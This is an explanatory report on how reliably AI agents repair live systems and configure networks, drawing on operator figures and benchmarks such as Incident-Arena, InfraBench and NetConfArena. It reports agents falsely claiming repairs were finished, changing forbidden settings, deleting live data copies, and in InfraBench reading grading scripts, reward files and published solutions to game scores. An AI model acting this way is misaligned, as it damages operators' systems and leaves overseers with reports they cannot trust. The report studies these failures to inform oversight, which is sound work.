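According to Microsoft, the agent can run any command that Azure's command-line tool offers. That would include deleting a database if the agent's permissions allowed it, whereas AWS's agent refuses all deletions. Microsoft says that even in Autonomous mode, an agent that lacks permission for a change asks a user for temporary access. A customer could therefore make the agent ask before each change, in any mode, by granting it only read permissions.

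Microsoft suggests starting in Review mode, watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then switching to Autonomous mode for the patterns the customer always approves. AWS takes a similar approach with its security service Continuum, which requires human sign-off at first and can later apply defined fixes itself, according to The Decoder's *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security*.

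Gradual trust is sensible, but a few weeks may be far too short. If a type of incident occurs once a week, the customer will see at most four proposals in that time. An agent that gets a third of such cases wrong would still get four in a row right about one time in five. Approval is also weak evidence of success, since the person approving may have made the same mistake as the agent. It would be better to count how many approved changes fixed the fault, and to wait for a minimum number of cases, however long that takes.

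### How many companies let agents act

The modes show what customers can allow, which may differ greatly from what they actually allow. In TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles*, Katie Norton, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, judges that agents that find a problem, fix it and verify the fix are "probably in the early adopter/early majority stage". She was describing what vendors of development and security tools offered in June 2026, and she did not give a count of customers.

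At AWS's conference in December, its chief executive, Matt Garman, said that customers commonly name lack of trust as what keeps them from putting agents into production. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports his reasoning that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its loops has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 loops without one (the exact figure is nearer 37%). This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing catches them, so it is too pessimistic for an agent that rechecks its measurements after a change. Garman was also launching a product meant to solve the problem. Still, Delta Air Lines, which spoke at the same conference, runs its agents under human supervision, according to MarketBeat. Both Garman and Delta were talking about business agents in general, and companies may be more or less willing to let an agent restart a server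 than move money.

### What operators' own figures can show

An operator has better access to its incidents than any outsider, so its figures are useful evidence. They can show that an agent is in use, and a well-run A/B test can show that it helps. But an average is hard to interpret if the operator doesn't describe the incidents behind it.

Suppose the online shop has 100 incidents a month. Engineers need 20 minutes for each of the 80 routine ones and three hours for each of the 20 hard ones, an average of 52 minutes. The shop then gives only the routine incidents to an agent, which also needs 20 minutes for each. If the shop compares the agent's average with the engineers' 52 minutes from last year, repairs will appear 2.6 times as fast, although the agent has saved no time.

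Now suppose the agent really is better and finishes each routine incident in five minutes. The shop could truthfully call it four times as fast on the incidents it handles. But the average over all 100 incidents would fall only from 52 minutes to 40, or 23%, because the hard ones take as long as before. AWS's claim of three to five times faster could describe either situation, or a far more impressive gain across every incident.

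Tests that use only simple cases create a similar problem. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of test applications in which about six faults were active at once. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active. On an earlier test with one fault at a time, leading agents had repaired up to 78.5% of faults. The two scores measure different things, and Tian and colleagues deliberately made their test harsher than a typical hour of real operations. Still, a success rate from isolated, well-defined incidents shouldn't be used to predict how agents will perform when many faults occur at once.

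A comparison group also matters because some faults go away by themselves, as when a burst of traffic passes or an overloaded service catches up. AI Operator finishes when the alert clears, so if Google counted every cleared alert as a success, it would credit the agent with some recoveries that needed no repair. Tian and colleagues avoid this by counting a repair only if the agent finishes it before the test software removes the fault. Comparing this year with last year is not enough either, because Google invested heavily in making its logs, playbooks and incident records searchable for its agents, and engineers would probably work faster with those even without the agents.

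Average repair time also leaves out the damage an agent causes. If an agent's bad change starts a second incident and engineers end it quickly, the average can even fall. Companies have little reason to publish such cases. In *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, Jacobs, citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that a 13-hour outage occurred in December 2025 after AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system without review. Amazon blames an engineer's overly broad permissions and calls AI's involvement a coincidence.

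Google could fill much of this gap with the method it used for Incident Hypothesis. It could let AI Operator act alone on a random half of minor incidents and have engineers approve its changes on the other half, then compare the two groups' time to mitigate and numbers of reverted changes and new incidents.

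## How reliably do agents repair running systems in tests?

Operators publish little about how often their agents' repairs work. Researchers can measure this in a test because they know what is broken. In a live repair benchmark, they deploy an application, send it simulated traffic and record its normal speed and error rate. They then inject a fault, such as a wrong setting or a defective release, and give the agent a short description of the problem, a time limit and access to some of the system's tools. When the agent reports that it has finished or runs out of time, a hidden grading program checks the system. The grading is hard to design because a system can look healthy while the fault remains.

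### Why a cleared alert is weak evidence

An agent could clear the online shop's alert about failed checkouts without a real repair. Restarting the checkout program might briefly free some database connections. Turning most shoppers away would let the rest pay. If unprocessed orders were piling up in a queue, deleting them would return the queue to its normal length but lose the orders. Raising the database's connection limit would be the right change, but it would not last if the agent left the old value in the pipeline's file.

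Some benchmarks would accept several of these. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that ITBench counts a fault as repaired when its alert clears, and that AIOpsLab requires only that every service be running afterwards.

Fu and colleagues also showed that a brief recovery can mislead an agent. They altered one task so that a separate program brought the database fault back about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent still reported the fault as resolved, each time after a test write that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. On the unaltered task, the agent repaired the fault in all 17 runs. An agent should therefore keep measuring for several minutes after a change, as the shop's agent did, rather than rely on a single good reading.

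### Incident-Arena

Fu and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2026, has 20 tasks on three applications. Thirteen of the tasks use an imitation of the chat service Slack that the researchers built, and the rest use an online-shop program or business-management software. The agent can read measurements and logs, but it can change only what the task allows, and it has one hour.

A run must pass two checks, one for recovery and one for safety. For recovery, traffic continues for three minutes after the agent stops, and the error rate, response times and share of successful requests must stay within limits taken from the healthy application. For safety, the grading program restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again, then verifies that the repair is still in place, protected data is intact and the agent stayed within the permitted settings. To test the grading, Fu and colleagues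 ran a scripted correct repair on every task, which always passed, and an agent that did nothing, which always failed.

They tested ten pairs of model and harness at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. Each pair attempted each task three times at each level, for a total of 3,000 runs. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness at the second-highest effort level, passed 64.3% of its runs. Averaged over all levels, Astra passed 59%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the weakest model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, passed 26%.

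Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The 64.3% comes from its summary, but its conclusion gives 65%, and its task-by-task results for the same configuration add up to 36 passes in 60 runs, or 60%. The analysis of failures covers 1,948 runs, while the results for each model imply 1,861. These differences are too small to change the overall findings, but the counts below are approximate.

| What went wrong | Failed runs |
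|---|---|
| An injected fault, or damage it had caused, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the fault's next trigger | 782 |
| The agent reported finishing while the service was still unhealthy | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting that the task did not permit | 448 |
| The agent never reported finishing | 317 |

One run can appear in several rows. Fu and colleagues identified the changed setting in 439 of the 448 runs with a forbidden change. In 261 of them, the agent changed a different part of the system from the one at fault. It changed a neighbouring setting in 70, moved the right setting too far in 57, and altered protected database settings in 51. In a real company, most of these mistakes would leave engineers with a second problem to find.

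Twelve of the tasks contained more than one fault. In 595 runs on these tasks, the agent made only part of the necessary repair, and 15 of those runs passed. In 549 of the 595, the agent reported that it had finished. Fixing one fault often improves the measurements, which makes any remaining faults easy to miss.

### Why complete repairs still failed

Agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs, they made every change in the reference repair, but only 59% of those runs passed.

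Of the 672 complete repairs that failed, 340 failed only the recovery gate. In some of these, the agent reported that it was done while a service was still restarting or a backlog was still clearing. More often, the fault had left damage that needed its own repair, such as duplicate records. Raising the shop's connection limit, for example, would let shoppers pay again, but anyone who had pressed "pay" twice during the fault might still have two orders.

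Another 329 runs failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes. In 145 of these runs, it moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time. In 38, it repaired a database connection pool and then raised its size above the permitted maximum.

When the agent made no further changes after completing the repair, runs passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% when it did. Of the runs that ended within two minutes of the last correct change, 72% passed, compared with 19% of those that continued for ten minutes or more. Fu and colleagues conclude that an agent should verify its repair under traffic and then make no further changes.

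These figures don't prove that stopping sooner leads to success, though the advice is sensible. An agent that sees the service still failing has good reason to continue, so a long delay may mean that the repair isn't working. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared runs of the same task, so harder tasks are unlikely to explain the difference, but some runs of a task may still have gone worse than others. A better test would have the harness block further changes for a few minutes after each repair, to see whether more runs passed.

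More reasoning effort barely helped. Across the eight models with five effort levels, the average pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a run rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The margin of error runs from a 4.8-point loss to a 13.8-point gain, so the true effect could be zero.

The test has only 20 tasks, with three runs per task at each level, so the margins of error are wide, from 43% to 74% for Astra and from 39% to 69% for Opus 5.5. These ranges overlap too much to establish which is better. Three of the eight authors, including the lead author, work at a company called Abundant AI. The team designed the tasks to target known weaknesses of leading models, so a 60% pass rate doesn't imply that an agent would repair 60% of a company's ordinary incidents.

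An operator also needs an agent to succeed repeatedly on the same kind of fault. Fu and colleagues estimate that Astra would pass a task five times in a row 33% of the time, averaged over the 20 tasks. Results varied widely between tasks, with Astra passing some every time and others never.

### Work left after the service recovers

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark with different tasks and mostly different models, found a similar weakness. It tested 18 pairs of model and harness on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. The tasks included restoring power to a physical server and repairing a degraded storage cluster. Agents had full administrator rights and usually 30 minutes. The strongest pair, Claude Fable 5 in the Claude Code harness, completed 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) perfectly.

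Gao and colleagues sorted their checks into three groups. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair survived a restart or similar event, and 38.9% of those on whether the agent had cleaned up afterwards. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it may not be typical.

One of those tasks reproduces a real incident at a university computing centre. After engineers rebuilt a server, its new identity no longer matched the one in a central registry, and users lost access to their data. Some agents trusted a status page that showed the server as approved and never compared the identities. Others corrected the mismatch but cut off a neighbouring server in the process. The strongest attempts restored access but left a marker showing that the incident was still open. Only 1 of 54 cleanup checks on this task passed, though a leftover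 marker does much less harm than a broken server. Gao and colleagues keep the grading criteria hidden from the agent, so vague instructions may account for some of these failures.

A more serious kind of leftover appeared in a task on a degraded storage cluster, where a setting that slowed recovery could remain on individual disks after the agent's visible repairs. Agents in 15 of the 18 pairs overlooked hidden settings of this kind at least once. As in many of Incident-Arena's failures, the agents stopped once the system looked healthy.

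InfraBench also shows that agents can do damage while diagnosing a problem, even with a step that seems as harmless as opening a database. In one task, a database's recent changes exist only in a separate log file. Opening the database before copying that file can make the database software discard the changes the agent is supposed to recover. Agents in 13 of the 18 pairs made this mistake at least once. Some agents also took destructive shortcuts, such as deleting live copies of data to force a database server to rejoin its cluster.

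### Background noise and overlapping faults

Incident-Arena and InfraBench give the agent one problem and time to solve it. Real systems also produce unrelated disturbances, and *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds these to its tests. While the agent investigates the main fault, a program may crash and restart elsewhere, or a few requests may go missing. These disturbances disappear by themselves, and the agent has to tell them apart from the main fault.

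SREGym has 90 problems, including some that an agent can't solve by finding a crashed program. In one, the parts of a hotel-booking application wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retry up to 30 times. The researchers send the application 3,000 requests a second and briefly overload its processors. Late replies then cause retries, which keep the system overloaded even after the processors are free again. The agent has to break this loop, for example by reducing the number of retries.

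Clark and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and a specialised repair agent called Stratus, with models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the problems, depending on the combination of agent and model. They handled faults in the application itself well but did worse on faults in lower layers, such as the operating system. Success rates differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure. When a problem contained several faults, agents tended to find only part of the explanation, as they did in Incident-Arena.

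Tian and colleagues' SRE-Marathon is much harsher, with about six faults active at once. Each run injects about 60 faults over an hour, and most last between four and twelve minutes. The test starts the agent every two minutes and stops it after 110 seconds, although the agent can leave notes for its next turn.

For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for linking it to the right alerts, a third for naming the faulty service and the code or setting responsible, and a third for repairing the fault. Each third counts only if the agent has earned the ones before it. The final score is the average over all faults, multiplied by 100 and halved if the agent attempted a forbidden operation. An agent that located every fault and repaired none would score 66.7, so the best agent, which scored 41.3, may have repaired almost nothing.

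No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. The method that reached 2.4% used no language model, only a table of fixed rules such as rolling back a service when its errors rise. It finished second with an overall score of 33.5, well ahead of Codex and Claude Code. The winner, Keep-agent, also used fixed rules to group alerts and called a language model only once per turn. When agents acted, they usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy.

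Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to keep costs down, so these results don't measure the best current agents. The load also made a large difference. A simple Kimi agent repaired half the faults in runs with five faults, 18% in runs with ten, and under 1% in the full test. In the shorter runs, the faults stayed active until the end, so the agent also had more time to repair each one.

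Tian and colleagues also measured whether users were better off with the agent than without it. They counted failed and slow requests during each run and compared the total with a run in which nobody intervened. Four of the methods increased this total by 24% to 51% with Kimi but reduced it with Luna. Each method was compared with only one run without intervention, so chance may account for part of the difference. Operators should still make this comparison, because an agent can repair some faults and leave users worse off overall.

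### A correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests diagnosis alone, using 754 faults recorded on two test applications. For each fault, the researchers broke a live system, ran a large set of diagnostic queries and saved the replies. An agent chooses its own queries and receives the saved replies, but it can't change anything. The saved replies keep each fault the same across runs, whereas in live tests the same injected fault may be mild in one run and severe in the next. Among eleven models tested in the same simple loop, the highest accuracy was 78% on one application and 68% on the other.

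Wang and colleagues also listed the evidence an agent needed to justify each diagnosis. On the first application, GPT-5 was right in 68% of cases, but in about half of those it had not collected all the necessary evidence. The researchers read 100 investigations by three models that reached a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to the underlying setting or component.

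A correct diagnosis reached this way may still not identify what to change. The shop's error message, for example, showed why checkouts had failed but not where the wrong limit had come from.

An agent that diagnoses an incident correctly may still choose the wrong action. *Can LLMs really recover microservice failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found that 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action, according to Fu and colleagues. If those rates applied to an agent that correctly diagnosed 70 of 100 incidents, it would choose a valid action for only about 27 to 42 of those 70. An operator who tests only the diagnosis could greatly overestimate how many repairs the agent will get right.

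Agents can also repair a fault without explaining it correctly. In SREGym, the highest repair rate was 78.5%, but no combination diagnosed more than 72.6% of the problems. The combination with the highest repair rate must therefore have repaired some faults that it had misdiagnosed, as judged by the language model that graded the diagnoses. Engineers do this too when they roll back a release before anyone knows which line of code is wrong. A rollback can end an outage quickly, but the fault may return with the next release.

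Most of these tests don't show how well people would do on the same tasks, but DBA-Bench, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), does. It has 106 scenarios on live PostgreSQL databases. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of them, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. Fu and colleagues don't say which models the automated methods used or how much time the administrators had, so the gap might be smaller with the newest agents. The administrators' high score suggests that the tasks are not simply impossible or unfair, which is harder to judge when only agents have taken a test.

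### Why scores from different tests can't be compared

| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Best automated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-Arena | 20 | The service recovers under traffic, and the repair is lasting and within limits | 64.3% of runs |
| InfraBench | 12 | The attempt passes every check for its task | 77.8% of attempts |
| SREGym | 90 | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 78.5% of problems |
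| SRE-Marathon | About 60 faults per run | Partial credit for linking, locating and repairing each fault | 41.3 out of 100 |
| DBA-Bench | 106 | Safe repair of a database | 17.9% of scenarios |
| Cloud-OpsBench | 754 | Correct component and type of fault, with no repair | 86% of cases on one application |

The tests in this table differ in their faults, time limits, permissions, models and criteria for success, so the results don't show that agents repair databases less reliably than other systems. Even with the same model and harness, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, results varied between two of the tests: it completed 72% of its InfraBench attempts perfectly but passed only 36% of its Incident-Arena runs.

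The choice of tasks can also change how models rank within a test. In Incident-Arena, Astra failed all 15 runs on a task where slow messages were followed by slow storage, while Opus 5.5 passed 13 of 15. On a task with a misleading storage volume, Astra passed 14 of 15 and Opus 5.5 passed 4. Adding more tasks like the first would erase Astra's lead.

An agent's accuracy also depends on its harness. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, in several harnesses. On their first application, it diagnosed 81% of cases correctly in a simple loop and 86% in Codex, the highest accuracy in the study. On the second, switching from the simple loop to Codex raised its accuracy from 55% to 67%, and the share of cases in which it collected all the necessary evidence from 38% to 81%. A company that builds its own harness may therefore get quite different results from a benchmark that tested the same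 model.

Some scores may include cheating. Gao and colleagues had a language model look for risky commands in the agents' logs, and 22 of the 27 it flagged were attempts to inspect the grading. One agent ran the grading script and read the files containing its rewards, and another downloaded a published solution. Gao and colleagues disclosed these runs but left them in the scores. Fu and colleagues asked four language models to judge in which of 2,272 runs the agent had behaved suspiciously. The share flagged ranged from 15% to 68% depending on the model, so these judgements can't establish how common cheating was.

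Comparisons between agents are more useful within a single test, where the tasks and grading are the same. A company choosing between two agents would do best to run both several times on copies of its own past incidents.

### What the test systems leave out

Incident-Arena runs each application on a single rented server. In a real company, applications often share databases and networks, and colleagues may be releasing new software during the incident. InfraBench doesn't yet include the managed services that cloud providers run for their customers, although many companies depend on them. These tests also largely leave out specialised network equipment and attackers, both of which add difficulties.

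Real alerts are sometimes false alarms. In Incident-Arena, InfraBench, SREGym and DBA-Bench, doing nothing is never the right answer, so an agent that always changes something is not penalized for it. On a real service, that agent would make needless changes after every false alarm. A benchmark could measure this by including healthy systems among its tasks and failing any agent that altered them.

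Other omissions may make agents look worse than they would in practice. A company can give its agent playbooks and records of past incidents, as Google does. When Wang and colleagues gave three models examples of successful past investigations, average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on one application but fell from 58% to 56% on the other. The tests also have no engineer to review the agent's plan, so they are closer to L4 than to the L2 arrangement that many companies would start with. A reviewer might notice a forbidden change or ask whether a second fault remains.

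Finally, mistakes in a test have no lasting effect. Incident-Arena and InfraBench build a fresh system for every run, so an agent that deletes data or changes the wrong setting only fails that run. On a live service, the data may be gone for good, and whoever handles the next incident has to work with the system as the agent left it.

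## Can agents configure networks safely?

The repair tests largely leave out routers, which pass packets of data between parts of a network. Changing a router safely is harder than changing a single service because routers depend on each other. Each router looks up a packet's destination in its own table of routes and sends the packet one step further, so the effect of changing one router depends on what the next one does with the packets it receives. The best agents now get most configuration tasks right on small test networks, but engineers still decide what to change on Alibaba's network, one of the few real networks for which an operator has published detailed results.

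### How valid commands can stop traffic

Suppose the online shop has three routers. Router A connects to the checkout servers and router C to the orders database. A direct link joins A and C, and router B has a link to each of them, which provides a spare path. The direct link needs maintenance, so an engineer asks an agent to move the traffic between the servers and the database onto the path through B. At the start, the routers use these routes:

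| Router | Next step toward the database | Next step toward the checkout servers |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | Direct connection |
| B | A | A |
| C | Direct connection | A |

B sends database traffic to A because the few office computers behind B have always used the fast link between A and C. The agent, which hasn't looked at B's routes, changes A:

```
on A: send traffic for the database to B

accepted
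```

Every checkout now fails because A sends each packet for the database to B, and B sends it back. The packet goes back and forth until it reaches its maximum number of steps and a router discards it. Each route is valid on its own, so neither router reports an error, and an agent that relied on the reply "accepted" would treat the change as successful.

The agent can end the loop by configuring B to send database traffic to C. Checkouts recover, and the direct link looks ready for maintenance. But C still sends the database's replies over that link. If the agent switches the link off at C's end, requests will reach the database but no replies will come back. If the agent runs on a machine behind A, it won't get replies from C either, so it can't log in to C to undo the change. Someone would have to go to C in person, or connect through a separate management network if the shop has one.

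Changing B and C before A would have avoided both failures. The order of the commands can therefore matter as much as their content.

In larger networks, engineers write few routes by hand. Routers use a routing protocol to exchange messages about which destinations they can reach, and each router calculates its routes from these messages. Many organisations use OSPF inside their own networks, and BGP connects the networks of different organisations. A change takes time to spread, and packets may loop or disappear until all the routers have consistent routes, a state engineers call convergence. If an agent checks too early, a correct change may appear to have failed, or traffic may still be flowing over an old route that is about to disappear.

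### NetConfArena

In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work. They collected exercises from router makers' manuals, public tutorials and community labs, and had a language model turn them into 96 task templates, which people then reviewed. They ran a reference solution for each template to confirm that the template's checks worked. Each template produced five tasks, 480 in all, that differed in details such as addresses and router names. Four models attempted every task twice, once with extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and once without. The researchers published the results of these 3,840 runs in August 2026.

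The agents worked on emulated routers, which run a router maker's own software on ordinary computers, so they received realistic error messages and had to wait for routes to settle. Each agent had 20 turns, and in each turn it could read or change configurations, run diagnostic commands, wait, or submit its work. Hidden checks then tested the network's behavior, such as whether traffic to a certain destination took the required path.

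| Model | Thinking | Average share of checks passed | Tasks with every check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 33.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 45.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 65.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 72.8% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | Off | 91.4% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | On | 93.3% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Off | 96.1% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | On | 86.2% | 73.8% |

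The best setting, DeepSeek-v4-pro with thinking turned off, passed 96.1% of checks on average but failed at least one check in about one task in seven. The share of tasks that pass every check is the better guide for an operator, because one wrong route can stop traffic, as when the shop's agent configured two of the three routers correctly but still cut off the database.

This agent was also fairly good at recognising when it had finished. It submitted its work in about 76% of runs, and about 96% of those submissions passed every check. In nearly all the other runs, it used up its 20 turns without submitting, although about half of those networks were correct. An operator could have an engineer inspect the network whenever the agent runs out of turns, but this wouldn't catch the 3.3% of runs in which the agent submitted a faulty network.

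Thinking helped the other three models but lowered DeepSeek-v4-pro's pass rate from 85.2% to 73.8%. In 7.9% of its runs with thinking, the model submitted without trying to configure anything. Liu and colleagues read these runs and found that the model sometimes wrote several actions in one turn, got an error because the harness accepted only one, and then submitted instead of trying again. These runs probably account for more than half of the drop, and a harness could prevent them by refusing submissions from an agent that has changed nothing. So the result is weak evidence that thinking makes a model worse at networking.

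Liu and colleagues also compared each finished configuration with the reference solution and found that similarity was a poor predictor of success. Qwen3-32B without thinking and DeepSeek-v4-pro with thinking had similar scores for matching the reference text (0.684 and 0.692 out of 1) but passed 23.3% and 73.8% of tasks, respectively. Many different configurations can produce the right behaviour, and one nearly identical to the reference can fail because of a single wrong line.

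In one successful run, a router accepted a command that undid the agent's earlier work. The agent had added a rule that made one route look longer to a neighbour, so that traffic would take a different path. When it added a rule for another destination on the same link, the router silently replaced the earlier rule with the new one. The agent found the problem only because it waited 30 seconds, checked which path the traffic was taking, and then reread the router's configuration. It moved the newer rule to a different router and passed every check on its nineteenth turn. Rejected commands are much easier to deal with than accepted ones that have the wrong effect. In the same run, two routers each rejected a command with an error message, and the agent corrected each on its next turn.

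### How the agents failed

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into four types, one of which was a lack of knowledge about a protocol. In one task, the agent had to make RIP, an old protocol, announce several destinations as a single summary. The agent used a workaround suited to other protocols, so the summary never appeared, and it made extra changes that disturbed settings the task needed.

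Other agents hesitated unproductively, including one that kept checking the state of its BGP connections but never finished setting them up. Checking isn't itself a bad sign, since the DeepSeek agents spent more than half their actions on it (not counting reading configurations and submitting), but an agent has to act on what it finds. Agents also gave up too early, as DeepSeek-v4-pro did when it submitted without changing anything.

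In the fourth type, specification deviation, the agent changed something the task had specified. One agent replaced the addresses it had been given with its own scheme. Its configuration was internally consistent but didn't fit the network the task described. On a company's network, other equipment would still use the old addresses, and a reviewer who checked the new configuration only for consistency could easily miss the mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harness compare each command with the values specified in the task before running it. They don't report how common each type was, so we can't tell how many failures this check would prevent.

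Success on one task also didn't guarantee success on another that was almost the same. Across the eight settings, differences between tasks from the same template accounted for a median of 57% of the variation in scores. Some of this variation may come from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the new addresses. Either way, an operator shouldn't assume that an agent will get a change right because it got a similar one right before.

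The test networks were small, and the tasks didn't cover rollback or equipment from several makers. Liu and colleagues also didn't test closed frontier models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the best agents available might score higher. But the checks may make the agents look better than they are. They test for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly forbids it, so a configuration could pass every check and still cut off a part of the network that the task never mentioned.

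### Predicting where packets will go

NetConfArena's agents learned the effects of a change only after making it, which is harmless on emulated routers but risky on live ones. Formal network verification works out the effects beforehand. Batfish, a widely used tool for this, reads every router's proposed configuration and a description of the links between them, then simulates the routing protocols to calculate each router's resulting routing table. From those tables it can compute where packets would go and check the result against properties that engineers specify.

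A property might be that A can reach a certain range of addresses, or that B's traffic to those addresses passes through C. For the shop, an engineer could require that the checkout servers can reach the database and receive its replies. Given the agent's planned change to A, Batfish would find the loop before it affected any shoppers. If the engineer also checked the configuration with the direct link switched off, Batfish would find that the replies could not reach the servers.

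If a property passes, it holds for all the packets it covers, provided that the tool's model of the network is accurate and routing has settled. This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary test provides. A ping, which sends a small packet and waits for a reply, can confirm only that one machine reaches another at that moment. A verifier can check every address in the shop's guest Wi-Fi range, so it can show that none of the hundreds of devices there can reach the database.

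However, a verifier checks only the properties someone has stated. If nobody wrote down that the office computers behind B need the database, a configuration that cuts them off will pass. Software such as Config2Spec can extract properties from a network's existing configuration, which saves a lot of work. But it can't distinguish the properties engineers intended from those that just happen to hold, so an old mistake that gives guests access to the database would become a property to preserve.

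The verifier's model of the equipment may also be wrong. A router with a software bug, or one that silently replaces a rule, may not behave as the verifier predicts. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, note that limited and sometimes inaccurate models of complex behaviour keep formal methods out of many real networks.

Verifying only the final configuration also misses problems that occur during the change. Even if the shop's final routes are correct, the agent could temporarily cause a loop by changing A before B. Engineers can reduce this risk by verifying the configuration after each planned step, but this doesn't cover the moments when routers are still exchanging messages, or show whether the spare path has enough capacity for the extra traffic.

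### Repairing a network with a verifier's help

Asadli and colleagues tested whether access to Batfish makes agents better at repairing networks. They used 231 broken configurations from CORNETTO, a benchmark that Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*. These networks are based on the layouts of real networks and are much larger than NetConfArena's, with an average of 86 routers and a maximum of 754. Each contains one to eight faults, such as two routers with the same identifier or a pair of filters applied in the wrong directions. On average, the faults alter 0.44% of the configuration's lines but break 6.8% of the network's properties, and about half in the worst case.

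The agent can look up which properties have failed, read any router's configuration, edit it and undo its edits. In some runs, it can also use the verifier to check which properties its edits have restored and which they have broken. It works only on copies of the configuration files, so its edits don't affect a live network.

Asadli and colleagues measured both repairs and new damage. Suppose a fault breaks ten properties, and the agent restores eight of them but breaks two others. Both measures are then out of twelve, the ten properties the fault broke plus the two the agent broke. The fix score is 8/12, or 67%, and the regression rate is 2/12, or 17%. Because new damage increases the total, an agent can't get a perfect fix score by repairing one part of the network at the expense of another.

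The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini, the strongest closed model in the study.

| How GPT-5 mini worked | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer, without tools | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| As an agent, without the verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| As an agent, with the verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| As an agent, with the verifier and the whole problem supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |

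Working as an agent improved both measures for all four models, by an average of 12 points for the fix score and 17 for the regression rate. Running GPT-5 mini as an agent cost about five times as much as getting a single answer from it, but that was only nine cents per task, which is negligible for a company losing sales during an outage.

The verifier mainly prevented damage. With it, GPT-5 mini broke fewer properties but also restored slightly fewer. Asadli and colleagues think the model edited more cautiously. Calls to the verifier may also have used up some of the model's 30 steps. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B's fix score rose from 18.6% to 20.0%, and its regression rate fell from 5.6% to 2.9%. Randomness in the models' answers might explain the small changes in fix score.

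These agents had an advantage they would rarely have on a real network. The verifier tested the same properties that determined their score, and Asadli and colleagues had derived those properties from a correct version of the configuration. GPT-5 mini's best fix score was still below 50%, and because the score gives partial credit, the model must have fully repaired fewer than half of the networks. A verifier can show that the checkout servers can't reach the database, but the agent still has to find the few lines responsible among thousands.

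In this experiment, the agent could submit a configuration even after the verifier reported that it broke something new. If the harness rejected every submission that broke a stated property, the regression rate would fall to zero, but the agent would lose some partial repairs, and unstated properties would remain unprotected.

Comparing these scores with NetConfArena's would be misleading, because CORNETTO's networks are much larger, the models are different, and an agent editing files can't see how live routers respond. GPT-5 mini is also small and was no longer new in 2026, so a current frontier model might do considerably better.

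### What network operators let agents do

*Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results from BiAn, a language-model system that helps engineers find the router or other device causing an incident on Alibaba's network. The network connected 87 data centres in January 2025. Finding the faulty device is difficult because it can set off alarms on many of its neighbours, and an average incident produces 26 megabytes of alerts.

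BiAn uses language models to summarise the alerts from 11 monitoring tools for each suspect device and to check for seven kinds of problem, such as a connection that keeps dropping. It then scores the devices by how serious their problems are. If the answer isn't clear, it also considers how the devices are connected and which one showed problems first. It repeats this step three times and averages the rankings, which reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers. The engineers receive a ranked list with explanations, so they can check the next device if the top suspect is healthy.

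BiAn changes nothing on the network, and the engineers decide what to do about the device. Other software at Alibaba does make changes without human approval, but it follows predefined rules. In a typical week, it resolves 2,377 anomalies, about 92% of the total, and leaves 202 to people, with the language model only advising them. An agent that made changes would have to handle those remaining cases, which engineers couldn't write rules for.

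During ten months of use, engineers with BiAn found the cause of incidents 20.5% faster on average than engineers without it, and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents. Alibaba assigned people of similar expertise to each method, but the comparison may still favour BiAn. The engineers using it were shadowing the incident, while those without it appear to have been on duty and may also have had to coordinate the response and keep other teams informed. Even so, Alibaba's engineers need only about two minutes to act once they know the cause, so a system that helps them find it sooner can save a lot of time without permission to change anything.

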